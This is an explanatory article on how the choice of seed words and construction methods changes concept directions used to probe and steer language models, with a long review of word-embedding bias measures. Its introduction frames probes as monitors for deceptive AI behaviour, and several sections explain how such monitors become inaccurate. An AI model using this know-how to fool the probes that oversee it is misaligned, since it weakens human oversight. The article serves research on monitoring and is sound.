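# Sensitivity of concept probes in language models to the choice of seed words

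## How a list of words becomes a direction in a model

A concept probe is a small calculation that scores how strongly a language model's internal activity expresses a concept, such as honesty, fear or deception. Researchers can't look the concept up inside the model, so they supply a seed list of examples, which can be words that stand for the concept, or pairs of words or short prompts that differ in it. They run the model on this list, record its internal activity as numbers, and reduce those numbers to one vector, called the concept direction. A different list gives a different vector, and how much the two vectors differ depends on every step between the words and the final numbers.

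This matters for AI safety because researchers propose using such directions as monitors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes as a promising way to monitor AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Researchers also add such directions to a running model to change what it does, so a poor seed list can make the monitor inaccurate and cause the intervention to change the wrong behaviour.

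### Word vectors and activations

The procedure is older than today's language models and began with static word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. An algorithm learns these vectors based on which words occur together in a large body of text, and words with similar meanings end up with vectors close to each other. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly examined an embedding learned from Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and terms.

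In such a space, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so the difference between two word vectors can serve as an axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "she" minus "he" as a gender axis and looked at where occupations fall along it. "Homemaker" and "nurse" lie near the "she" end, and "maestro" and "skipper" lie near the "he" end.

Two measures recur in this kind of work. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths:

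cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses it to compare how close two sets of words are to two other sets. Projection, (u · v) / ‖v‖, divides by the length of v alone and measures how far u extends along v. A long vector can therefore have a large projection but a modest cosine similarity.

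A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, give the example of "truthfulness", which becomes "truth", "ful" and "ness". Each token starts with a fixed vector, its input embedding, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the result at each position, and the layer adds both outputs to the token's running vector. An activation is this running vector at one layer and one token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the input embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. In the models they study, it has several thousand entries.

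The word "bank" has one vector in a static embedding, but in a language model its activation differs from sentence to sentence. The researcher must therefore choose the surrounding text, the layer, and the token at which to record, as well as the words themselves. These choices can change the result. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations on true and false statements at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. When they recorded at the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word along the main axis of variation, so those ending in "China" fell together whether or not they were true.

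### What a seed list can look like

The shortest seed list is a single word that names the concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses vectors for words such as "bread" and "aquariums". Building a vector from one word requires a prompt that contains it, such as a request to talk about it. It also requires other activations to subtract, because activations reflect grammar, position and format as well as meaning. The same paper builds an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt that contains text in capitals.

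In a pair of antonyms, each word serves as the contrast for the other. For the concept of utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is, one of the methods Zou and colleagues use is to subtract the activation on "Hate" from the activation on "Love". The pair is quick to write, but "love" and "hate" differ in more than pleasantness, and the result includes those other differences too.

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to guess the target word from clues instead of naming it. The list money, finance, teller, account points to "bank", while money, finance, bonds, reserve points to "treasury". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of meaning, and the other clues distinguish the two words. They also tried a short cut, subtracting one word's input embedding from the other's. An automatic judge rated, from 0 to 2, how clearly each vector moved Llama-3.1-8B's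 sentence completions towards the target. On sentences that already suited the target word, the clue lists averaged 1.28 and the embedding difference 0.43. Wang and colleagues applied the embedding difference at the layer and strength they had tuned for the clue lists, which puts it at some disadvantage. Still, the gap is good reason not to treat a vector from the input embeddings and one from the middle layers as interchangeable, even when both represent the same two words.

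A seed list can also consist of labels that another model expands into text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) write one sentence describing a concept and its opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (earning credit by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task). A generator model turns the sentence into 1,000 stories for each side, across five languages and ten genres. It writes both stories from a shared setup, to hold everything but the concept constant. They did this for 1,036 pairs, and they treat the pair as the unit because one concept set against two different opposites can yield two different directions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) similarly starts from 171 emotion words. When the seeds are labels, people supply very few words, and the generator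 chooses nearly all the text that the model under study will process.

For honesty and deception, the usual seed list is a pair of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues use "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same instruction with "a deceptive person" instead. The same factual sentence follows both, so any difference in activation on that sentence must come from the instruction. They leave out the sentence's last five tokens, which keeps the probe from learning whether the sentence is true.

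Answer tokens provide the most compact contrast. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, use each multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. Marks and Tegmark have the model complete "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE after each statement, and use the balance between the two words to find which activations matter for the answer. This format makes texts easy to match, but it ties the concept to a particular way of answering. The activation at the final position also largely encodes the next word. When Marks and Tegmark decoded the activations there directly, the top words were "true", "True" and "TRUE".

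### Three constructions

Suppose the seed list produces N pairs of texts. In pair i, h₊ᵢ is the activation on the text that expresses the concept, h₋ᵢ is the activation on its partner from the contrast set, and dᵢ = h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ is the difference.

**Difference in means.** Average the activations on each side and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

With matched pairs, averaging first and subtracting first give the same direction. In a list of N pairs, replacing one pair changes the direction v by (new difference − old difference)/N, so the effect of a bad pair shrinks as the list grows but never disappears. Activation Addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, takes the whole direction from one pair of prompts.

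Im and Li proved that the mean of the differences dᵢ between paired activations is the single vector v that shifts each contrast activation to its partner with the smallest average squared error, which is a reason to prefer the mean. Setting the derivative of Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − v‖² to zero gives Σᵢ (dᵢ − v) = 0, and only the mean satisfies this equation. The proof takes the pairs as given, so if every pair differs in formality as well as honesty, the best vector by this standard includes both differences.

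**First principal component of the differences.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the pair differences, it gives

v = the unit vector that maximises Σᵢ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. Zou and colleagues first scale every difference to the same length, typically use between 5 and 128 pairs, and afterwards consult the labels to fix the sign, because PCA cannot distinguish v from −v.

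Standard PCA subtracts the average difference, d̄, before looking for variation, but d̄ is the shift that the researcher wants to find. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, nothing would remain to analyse. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids this problem by reversing half of the differences, so that the main variation runs between the two opposed groups. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a variant that measures each activation from the midpoint of its own pair. The two members then sit at dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, so their average is zero and subtracting it leaves the shift intact. Bolukbasi and colleagues centre their gender pairs in the same way.

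Im and Li tested steering on seven multiple-choice behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the difference in means worked best on all seven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the model gave the wanted answer an average probability of 86% with the difference in means, 79% with a classifier's weights and 64% with the PCA direction. The PCA direction did poorly because, as a plot of the activations showed, it was nearly perpendicular to the line along which the two sets differed. Their PCA formula leaves all the differences pointing the same way, so the result is stronger evidence against that variant than against the versions with reversed or centred pairs.

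**Weights of a linear classifier.** Here the researcher trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell the two sets apart:

P(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until the formula assigns high probabilities to texts with the concept and low ones to the contrast set. The direction is w, which is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can separate sets that the difference between their means separates poorly.

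The classifier pays for this by tilting. Marks and Tegmark illustrate the problem with hypothetical data in which truth lies along one axis and some other feature lies along a slanting one, varying independently of truth. Logistic regression turns away from the truth axis to reduce interference from the other feature, whereas the difference in means stays on it. Sadeghi and Becker make the relation between the two exact with a family of directions:

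w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much activations vary in each direction within each set, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same set vary a lot. When λ is very large, all directions get nearly equal weight and the formula returns the difference in means. When λ is small, the formula approaches the Fisher discriminant, a classic classifier. The researcher cannot set λ to zero when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because Σ then has no inverse.

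Sadeghi and Becker found that, in all three models they tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that steered best. Directions closer to the difference in means steered better. Two research groups can therefore start from the same seed list, each choose a sensible method for its purpose, and end up with different vectors.

### Probing and steering

To probe, the researcher projects a new activation onto the direction:

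score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

A high score counts as evidence that the text expresses the concept. Some groups vary the formula. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, take the cosine between h and v, which removes the effect of the activation's length.

To steer, the researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite concept. Every later layer then computes from h′ instead of h. Activations differ greatly in size between models and layers, so the same α could have a trivial effect at one layer and an overwhelming effect at another. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore scale v to length one and multiply it by the typical activation length at the layer. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. It wrote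 that determination and hard work let anyone break free when steered towards hardiness, and that people are often stuck where they were born when steered towards helplessness.

### An invented example in two dimensions

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two entries. The first represents the concept, honesty, and the second an unrelated property, formality. A researcher writes three pairs of texts and gets activation differences of (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, −0.2) and (0.8, 1.3). In the third pair, the honest text is also much more formal than its partner.

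The difference in means over all three pairs is (0.9, 0.4). Removing the third pair changes it to (0.95, −0.05), which turns the direction by about 27 degrees. A new text with activation (0.2, 0.9), which is very formal and only slightly honest, scores 0.55 on the three-pair direction and 0.15 on the two-pair direction. With an alarm threshold of 0.4, only the three-pair probe would flag the text.

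The choice of method interacts with the choice of pairs, as the same text shows:

| Pairs | Construction | Angle from the honesty axis | Score of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | Difference in means | −3° | 0.15 |
| All three | Difference in means | 24° | 0.55 |
| All three | PCA, each pair centred on its midpoint | 35° | 0.68 |
| All three | PCA of raw differences, average subtracted | 95° | 0.88 |
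| All three | Fisher discriminant | 6° | 0.30 |

PCA of the raw differences gives a direction almost entirely along the formality axis, because the differences vary most in formality across the three pairs. The last row also assumes that, within each set of texts, formality has a variance of 1.0 and honesty 0.25, with no correlation between them. The discriminant therefore gives formality less weight, which corrects most of the error. This works only because formality varies within each set. If every honest text were formal and every dishonest one casual, formality would hardly vary within either set, and the same formula would give it more weight.

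The error also affects steering. With α = 2, the three-pair difference in means moves the text from (0.2, 0.9) to (2.0, 1.7), and the two-pair version moves it to (2.1, 0.8). Both vectors raise honesty by nearly the same amount, but the three-pair vector also makes the output considerably more formal. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.89, and judged by that alone they would seem nearly interchangeable.

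In a real model the axes have no labels, so a researcher cannot spot the third pair by looking at its second entry, but pairs like it are common. Bolukbasi and colleagues expected that differences between gendered word pairs might be roughly parallel and found that they were not. They attribute this to different pairs carrying different associations, some words having a second meaning (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and word counts in any finite body of text being partly due to chance. Zou and colleagues warn of the same problem in language models, where a small random sample of texts sometimes shares a superficial feature and the first principal component captures that feature instead of the concept.

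## What the debate on bias in word embeddings found

Researchers first documented the effect of seed lists while measuring social bias in static word embeddings. They asked whether an embedding learned from ordinary text places "nurse" closer to women than to men, or African-American names closer to unpleasant words. Every method they used needed a list of words to represent each group or quality. The first studies, in 2016, reported large and plausible associations. From 2019 on, other researchers changed the words on the lists, and many scores for individual words changed as well, although some of the broad associations remained.

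### The first gender pairs and the WEAT

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their gender direction from ten word pairs, among them she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and for words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind. They then used each pair as a simple classifier. With the she–he pair, for example, a word counts as female if its vector lies closer to "she" than to "he".

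Most pairs matched the crowd's judgments on roughly 80 to 90% of the words, but they were not interchangeable. Daughter–son reached 93% on definitions and 91% on stereotypes. Mary–John reached only 75% on definitions but 87% on stereotypes, while female–male reached 84% and 75%. In a PCA of the ten pairs' difference vectors, one component explained most of the variance, whereas for ten random vectors the explained variance declines gradually across components. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this component as the gender direction, but the word "male" falls on its female side, though less far than "female". They suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the cause.

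The occupation analysis used only the pair she–he, because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. The occupations' positions on this axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, and 0.81 with their positions in a second embedding, which was trained on web pages with a different algorithm. The result therefore does not depend on one body of text. But the analysis used the same pair in both embeddings, so the 0.81 correlation is not evidence about other pairs.

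Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, took their lists from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words together, for example flower names with pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarity and called the result the WEAT. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), with two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is

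s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up these associations over each target set and subtracts:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of all the scores:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

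A permutation test is used to assess significance. As *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes it, the researcher pools the target words and divides them into two sets of equal size in every possible way. The p-value is the share of divisions for which S is larger than for the original sets. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. The test keeps the attribute words the same and only rearranges target words already on the list, so a low p-value is no evidence that the result would hold with other words.

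Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an embedding trained on web text. The effect size d was 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, and 1.41 for European-American and African-American names with the same kind of attributes. These values are large, since Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that d always lies between −2 and 2. They also showed that d reaches 2 when all words in X have the same association and all words in Y have exactly the opposite one, however weak these associations are. An effect size of 1.5 therefore means that the scores of the two sets overlap little, but it does not measure how far apart they are. A large effect size also does not guarantee statistical significance, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out.

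### Why "door" can come out as male or female

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how much the outcome can depend on the attribute words. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words that have no gender, and changed only the words that stood for male and female:

| Attribute words | Statistic | Effect size | p-value | Outcome |
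|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine vs. feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more male |
| girlish vs. boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman vs. man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more female |

They obtained the same pattern for "dog" and "cat".

The table's extreme values arise because each set has only one word. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. The permutation test compares only two divisions, the original and its reverse. The p-value is 0 if the original statistic is positive, because neither division exceeds it, and 0.5 if it is negative, because the reverse exceeds it. If the researchers had listed "boyish" before "girlish", the inconclusive row would have had a statistic of 0.042 and a p-value of 0. Lists of eight or more words avoid this problem, so this part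 of the demonstration is weak evidence against the WEAT as researchers normally use it.

The change of sign is a more general problem. Schröder and colleagues rewrote the association of a single word as

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) · ‖â − b̂‖

where â and b̂ are the averages of the attribute vectors after scaling each to length one. The WEAT therefore scores words along a difference in means, and the attribute lists determine that direction. For two target words x and y, also scaled to length one, the statistic is (x − y) · (â − b̂). The difference between "door" and "curtain" presumably has little to do with gender, so it is nearly perpendicular to any gender direction. A small turn of the direction is then enough to change the sign. The formula also shows that the largest possible score for a single word is ‖â − b̂‖, which varies with the attribute words and with the embedding. A score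 of 0.05 from one list may be strong and the same score from another list weak.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the WEAT has a second flaw. A word with no gender association gets a score of 0 only if the two attribute words are equally frequent in the training text. They concede that this rarely matters for gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't form such natural pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but it can also underestimate it. Schröder and colleagues showed that the effect size is 0 if both target sets contain the same mix of male- and female-associated words, even though the individual words are biased.

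### What RIPA fixes

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

RIPA scores a word w by its dot product with (x − y) / ‖x − y‖, where x and y are the vectors of a pair of seed words. For several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces this vector. The WEAT divides by the lengths of x and y separately, so a word with equal dot products with both can still get a nonzero score. RIPA subtracts first and divides by one common length, so x and y don't need to be equally frequent. In an embedding that reproduces its training text perfectly, RIPA is proportional to log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)], which compares how likely w is to occur near x and near y.

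RIPA has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such a test would require data on how often the words occur together in the training text, which the vectors alone do not contain, because an association based on a few occurrences may be due to chance. They see this as a reason to distrust the WEAT's p-values as well.

They also claim that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. Replacing man–woman with king–queen, for example, should have a negligible effect. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tried this on 320 professions, and the measured bias of 91 (28%) changed from male to female or the reverse. The proof remains valid, but it assumes that the difference vectors are nearly parallel, and those of real gender pairs are not.

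Using several pairs does not always help either. Schröder and colleagues constructed a case in which the first principal component misses the concept altogether. Suppose two pairs have the differences (−2, 4) and (−2, −4), which match on the first axis and are opposite on the second. The difference in means is (−2, 0), the shared part. The first principal component, with each pair centred on its midpoint, lies along the second axis, where the vectors vary most. A word that leans towards neither group can then get the highest possible bias score.

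Word lists also matter when researchers try to remove a bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each gender-neutral word's vector its projection onto the gender direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this can be equivalent to training on unbiased text, but only for the word pairs that define the direction, so removing the man–woman direction doesn't guarantee the same result for policeman–policewoman. The method also needs a second list, of words such as "king" that should keep their gender. With the list that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated, the procedure preserved 16.5% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. With the same removal step but a different rule for choosing the words, it preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

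Researchers are still revising the test. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) adds a whitening step, which evens out the variation in the embedding space before the comparison. This changes the geometry, but researchers must still choose which words to compare.

### Different pairs, plurals and capital letters

Zhang and colleagues then tested all ten of the original gender pairs on the same Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. They scored the 320 professions with each pair and recorded only whether each profession came out male or female. They did this with three scoring rules. The first is the difference between two cosine similarities, which is the WEAT association with a single word on each side. The second is RIPA. The third, the neighbourhood bias metric, counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean female and how many lean male.

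They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last two columns compare each profession with its own plural and with its spelling in capitals, averaged over the ten pairs:

| Scoring rule | Agreement among the ten pairs | Word and its plural | Word and its form in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
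| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Neighbourhood metric | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Under the first two rules, only about a quarter of the professions kept the same gender with every pair. RIPA classed "surgeon" as male with she–he and as female with woman–man. With she–he, the difference of cosines classed "surgeon" as male but "surgeons" as female. Capitalising the pair also changed the results. Under the difference of cosines, the agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy had a kappa of only 0.03.

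A kappa based on signs counts a profession's move from just above zero to just below it as a full disagreement, which overstates the instability. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the changes. Changing the word pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation about two thirds of the time, so small shifts across zero cannot account for all of the disagreement.

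Geometry explains much of the disagreement between word pairs. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, against 0.00 for randomly chosen words. That is high for an embedding, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions 60 degrees apart give the same sign to only two thirds of vectors scattered evenly in space, which is a kappa of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with more similar difference vectors also agreed more often on the professions. When the pair was held fixed, RIPA and the difference of cosines had a kappa of 0.83, so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice between these two formulas.

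They also checked the scores against words whose gender is known. The difference of cosines had an average kappa of 0.42 with the correct gender for animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", and 0.17 for personality traits that a standard psychological inventory lists as stereotypically male or female. For the traits, mother–father did best of the ten pairs, while woman–man, seemingly the more obvious choice, was close to chance.

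Zhang and colleagues also questioned the best-known example in the field, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". An algorithm solves it by subtracting "man" from "computer programmer", adding "woman" and finding the nearest word. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the two steps nearly cancel and the result stays close to "computer programmer". The same procedure completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". It gave the expected partner for 22% of 550 word pairs that have nothing to do with gender, and for 76% of the singular and plural pairs. The near-cancellation explains why the answer is a word similar to "computer programmer", but not fully why "homemaker" comes before other similar words. The small remaining gender difference may still play a part in that.

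### Averages are steadier than single pairs

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable result on some of the same questions. They trained embeddings on two Reddit forums and on Wikipedia with two algorithms, repeating each training run 32 times from different random starting points, and measured bias with 23 gender word pairs. Most scores changed little between repetitions, though those for rare words were less stable. Scores were also mostly consistent across the 23 pairs, with values of at least 0.7 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the items of a test agree.

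The result of Du and colleagues seems to contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Cronbach's alpha describes the whole set of pairs and rises with the number of pairs. If all pairs vary equally, 23 of them reach an alpha of 0.7 with an average correlation of only 0.09. An average over many pairs can therefore be stable even if any two of them disagree on a large share of words. The result of Du and colleagues is reassuring for a researcher who averages 23 pairs, but not for one who relies on she–he alone.

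But their study also found that the three scoring rules Zhang and colleagues had used generally did not agree with one another. The embedding algorithm alone explained 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word. A list that is consistent on one body of text may also not be consistent on another. Eight words for mathematics formed a consistent set on the forum for science questions, but on the forum for history questions their consistency was low and varied greatly with the algorithm and the scoring rule.

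### Testing published lists against each other

All these studies started from a small set of gender words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed lists from 18 earlier papers and compared the results they give on the same text. They trained small embeddings on 20 random resamples each of New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and Goodreads book reviews.

One experiment used six published lists of female words to compare how negatively women are portrayed in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography. The measure was the cosine similarity between each list and an average vector for unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. With some lists the two genres did not differ significantly, and with others they differed a great deal, so a scholar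 making this comparison would reach a conclusion that depended on the choice of list.

Part of this variation reflects real differences in meaning between the lists, which the label "female" does not show. Four of them consist mainly of general words such as "woman", "she" and "daughter". One contains roles such as "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman". Another, from the same paper, contains occupations such as "nanny" and "librarians", which Antoniak and Mimno catalogue as stereotype words. A text can describe nuns and nannies differently from women in general.

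In another experiment, Antoniak and Mimno kept the same words and changed only how they were paired. With the original pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the first principal component explained far more variance than the others, and the words at its two ends were clearly female and male. After the pairs were shuffled, no single component dominated and the ends were harder to tell apart. One shuffled version, later used by van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, pairs "woman" with "his" and "mary" with "son". The vectors then include differences of grammar and family role, which largely cancel out in the original pairs. This sensitivity to pairing is a weakness of PCA. Shuffling does not affect a difference in means, because the average of each side stays the same.

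The effect was reversed for social class, where the first component explained more variance with shuffled pairs than with deliberate pairs such as richest–poorest. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference. A high share of explained variance is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the intended concept, since shuffling the pairs can increase that share.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured coherence, which is how well a direction separates the two word lists that produced it. They ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the direction and took the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933. A pair of female and male lists with words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909, while another with rarer words such as "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" scored 0.375. The lowest score, 0.050, came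 from two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans, both of which include "Harris" and "Robinson".

To study this more systematically, they generated many artificial lists, each made up of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar the two lists in a pair were, the less variance the first component explained, with a correlation of −0.67 in the Wikipedia embedding. When two lists lie close together, the difference between them is small, and the peculiarities of individual words account for more of it. A poorly chosen word can therefore distort the result more when a researcher tries to separate two related concepts than when they compare career with family.

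Van der Togt and colleagues tried to reproduce these experiments in 2022. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and correspondence with Antoniak. They confirmed that the female lists diverge, that shuffling spoils the gender direction and that similar lists have low coherence. The link between similarity and explained variance was less general than originally suggested. It appeared in the Wikipedia and New York Times embeddings, but was nearly absent or slightly positive in both sets of Goodreads reviews. They also could not reproduce the reported vocabulary sizes. For Wikipedia, they counted 228,318 different words, while the original count was 546,828. The finding that lists for the same concept can disagree still holds, but these results weaken any general rule for predicting how well PCA will work from the similarity of two lists alone.

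### Associations that held with other lists

Some findings held when researchers changed the lists. Caliskan and colleagues repeated their comparison of European-American and African-American names with a different set of names, taken from an experiment with job applications. They used two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and found effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the attribute words with much larger lists from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse text, and again found European-American names closer to the pleasant words. It found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names, so the larger lists did not produce a bias in every comparison.

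Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender association of occupations in word embeddings with employment statistics. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that the association closely tracked the share of women and men in each occupation. It would not do so if the score depended mainly on which words happened to be on the list.

These results are compatible with the instability that Zhang and colleagues found. If two groups of words lie far apart along the true gender axis and do not differ otherwise, a direction that is off by 60 degrees still shows half of the gap between them, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The same error can change the sign for a single word near the middle. Imperfect lists can therefore detect a large difference between groups, but they are much less suitable for ranking individual words or comparing two texts that differ slightly. For example, even the worst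 of the original gender pairs classified three quarters of the crowd's words correctly.

### Whether the scores predict bias in applications

A stable score could still be of little use if it were unrelated to what a system does. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores are related to bias in systems that use static word embeddings. They built systems for coreference resolution, which means deciding which person a word such as "she" refers to, and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. For each system, they measured how much precision or recall differed between groups, such as women and men in stereotyped occupations.

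They then made the embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change they measured the WEAT effect size and the bias of the finished system. If the WEAT effect size had been a good predictor of the system's bias, the two would have risen and fallen together.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) correlated positively with measures of bias in applications in only a few conditions. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings, but there was none for fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words. In English hate speech detection, recall correlated positively with the WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text, so the combined data showed no relation. In Spanish, the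 combined data showed no positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

The conditions favoured the WEAT because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the embeddings with word lists they had expanded from the WEAT's own. The changes therefore affected the words that the test measures. The coreference test also used many of the same career words, which may be why it showed the clearest relation. But the study covered only classification tasks and static embeddings, so its numbers do not apply directly to directions in a language model's activations.

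Their work on Spanish also shows how a word list can fail in translation. An existing Spanish version of the WEAT translated the English words literally. Most of its nouns for science and for art were grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding. Names such as "Amy" also had unintended upper-class connotations in Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, and wrote a new list for migrants.

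They still consider the WEAT a good tool for its original purpose of describing bias in human texts. In their view, developers who want to reduce bias in a system can either find the combination of word lists, embedding algorithm and task for which the score is predictive, or test the finished system directly. They recommend testing directly, since a developer would have to do so anyway to find out whether the first option had worked.

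## Where the lists come from

The gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and the word lists of Caliskan and colleagues both spread, because later researchers often copied them instead of writing new ones. Antoniak and Mimno tried to trace the origin of the 178 seed lists in their survey. They sorted the sources into seven kinds and counted how many of the 18 papers used each:

| Source of the words | Papers | Example | Main risk |
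|---|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | Frequent identity terms in Wikipedia | Unintended words stay in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues | Words can be rarer or mean something else in the new texts |
| Social sciences | 6 | Words from the Implicit Association Test | A respected source can take the place of a check |
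| The researchers' own choice | 5 | Identity terms picked by hand for Twitter data | The researchers' own social biases |
| Dictionaries and lexicons | 3 | Lists of positive and negative words | Earlier validation may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Ratings from an online job platform | Popular stereotypes end up in the list |
| Population statistics | 2 | Names from the US census | Names are a crude stand-in for a group, and the texts may not be American |

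The counts add up to 32 because many papers combined sources. Researchers often edited lists they took from elsewhere by hand, so their own judgment shaped the lists in more than the five papers in that row.

### Errors in published lists

Some lists contain words that distort the measurement. One list for "unpleasant" includes "cancer", "divorce", "jail" and "poverty". If a collection of texts mentions cancer more often in connection with one group of people, that group will score as more unpleasant, even if nobody in the texts speaks badly of it.

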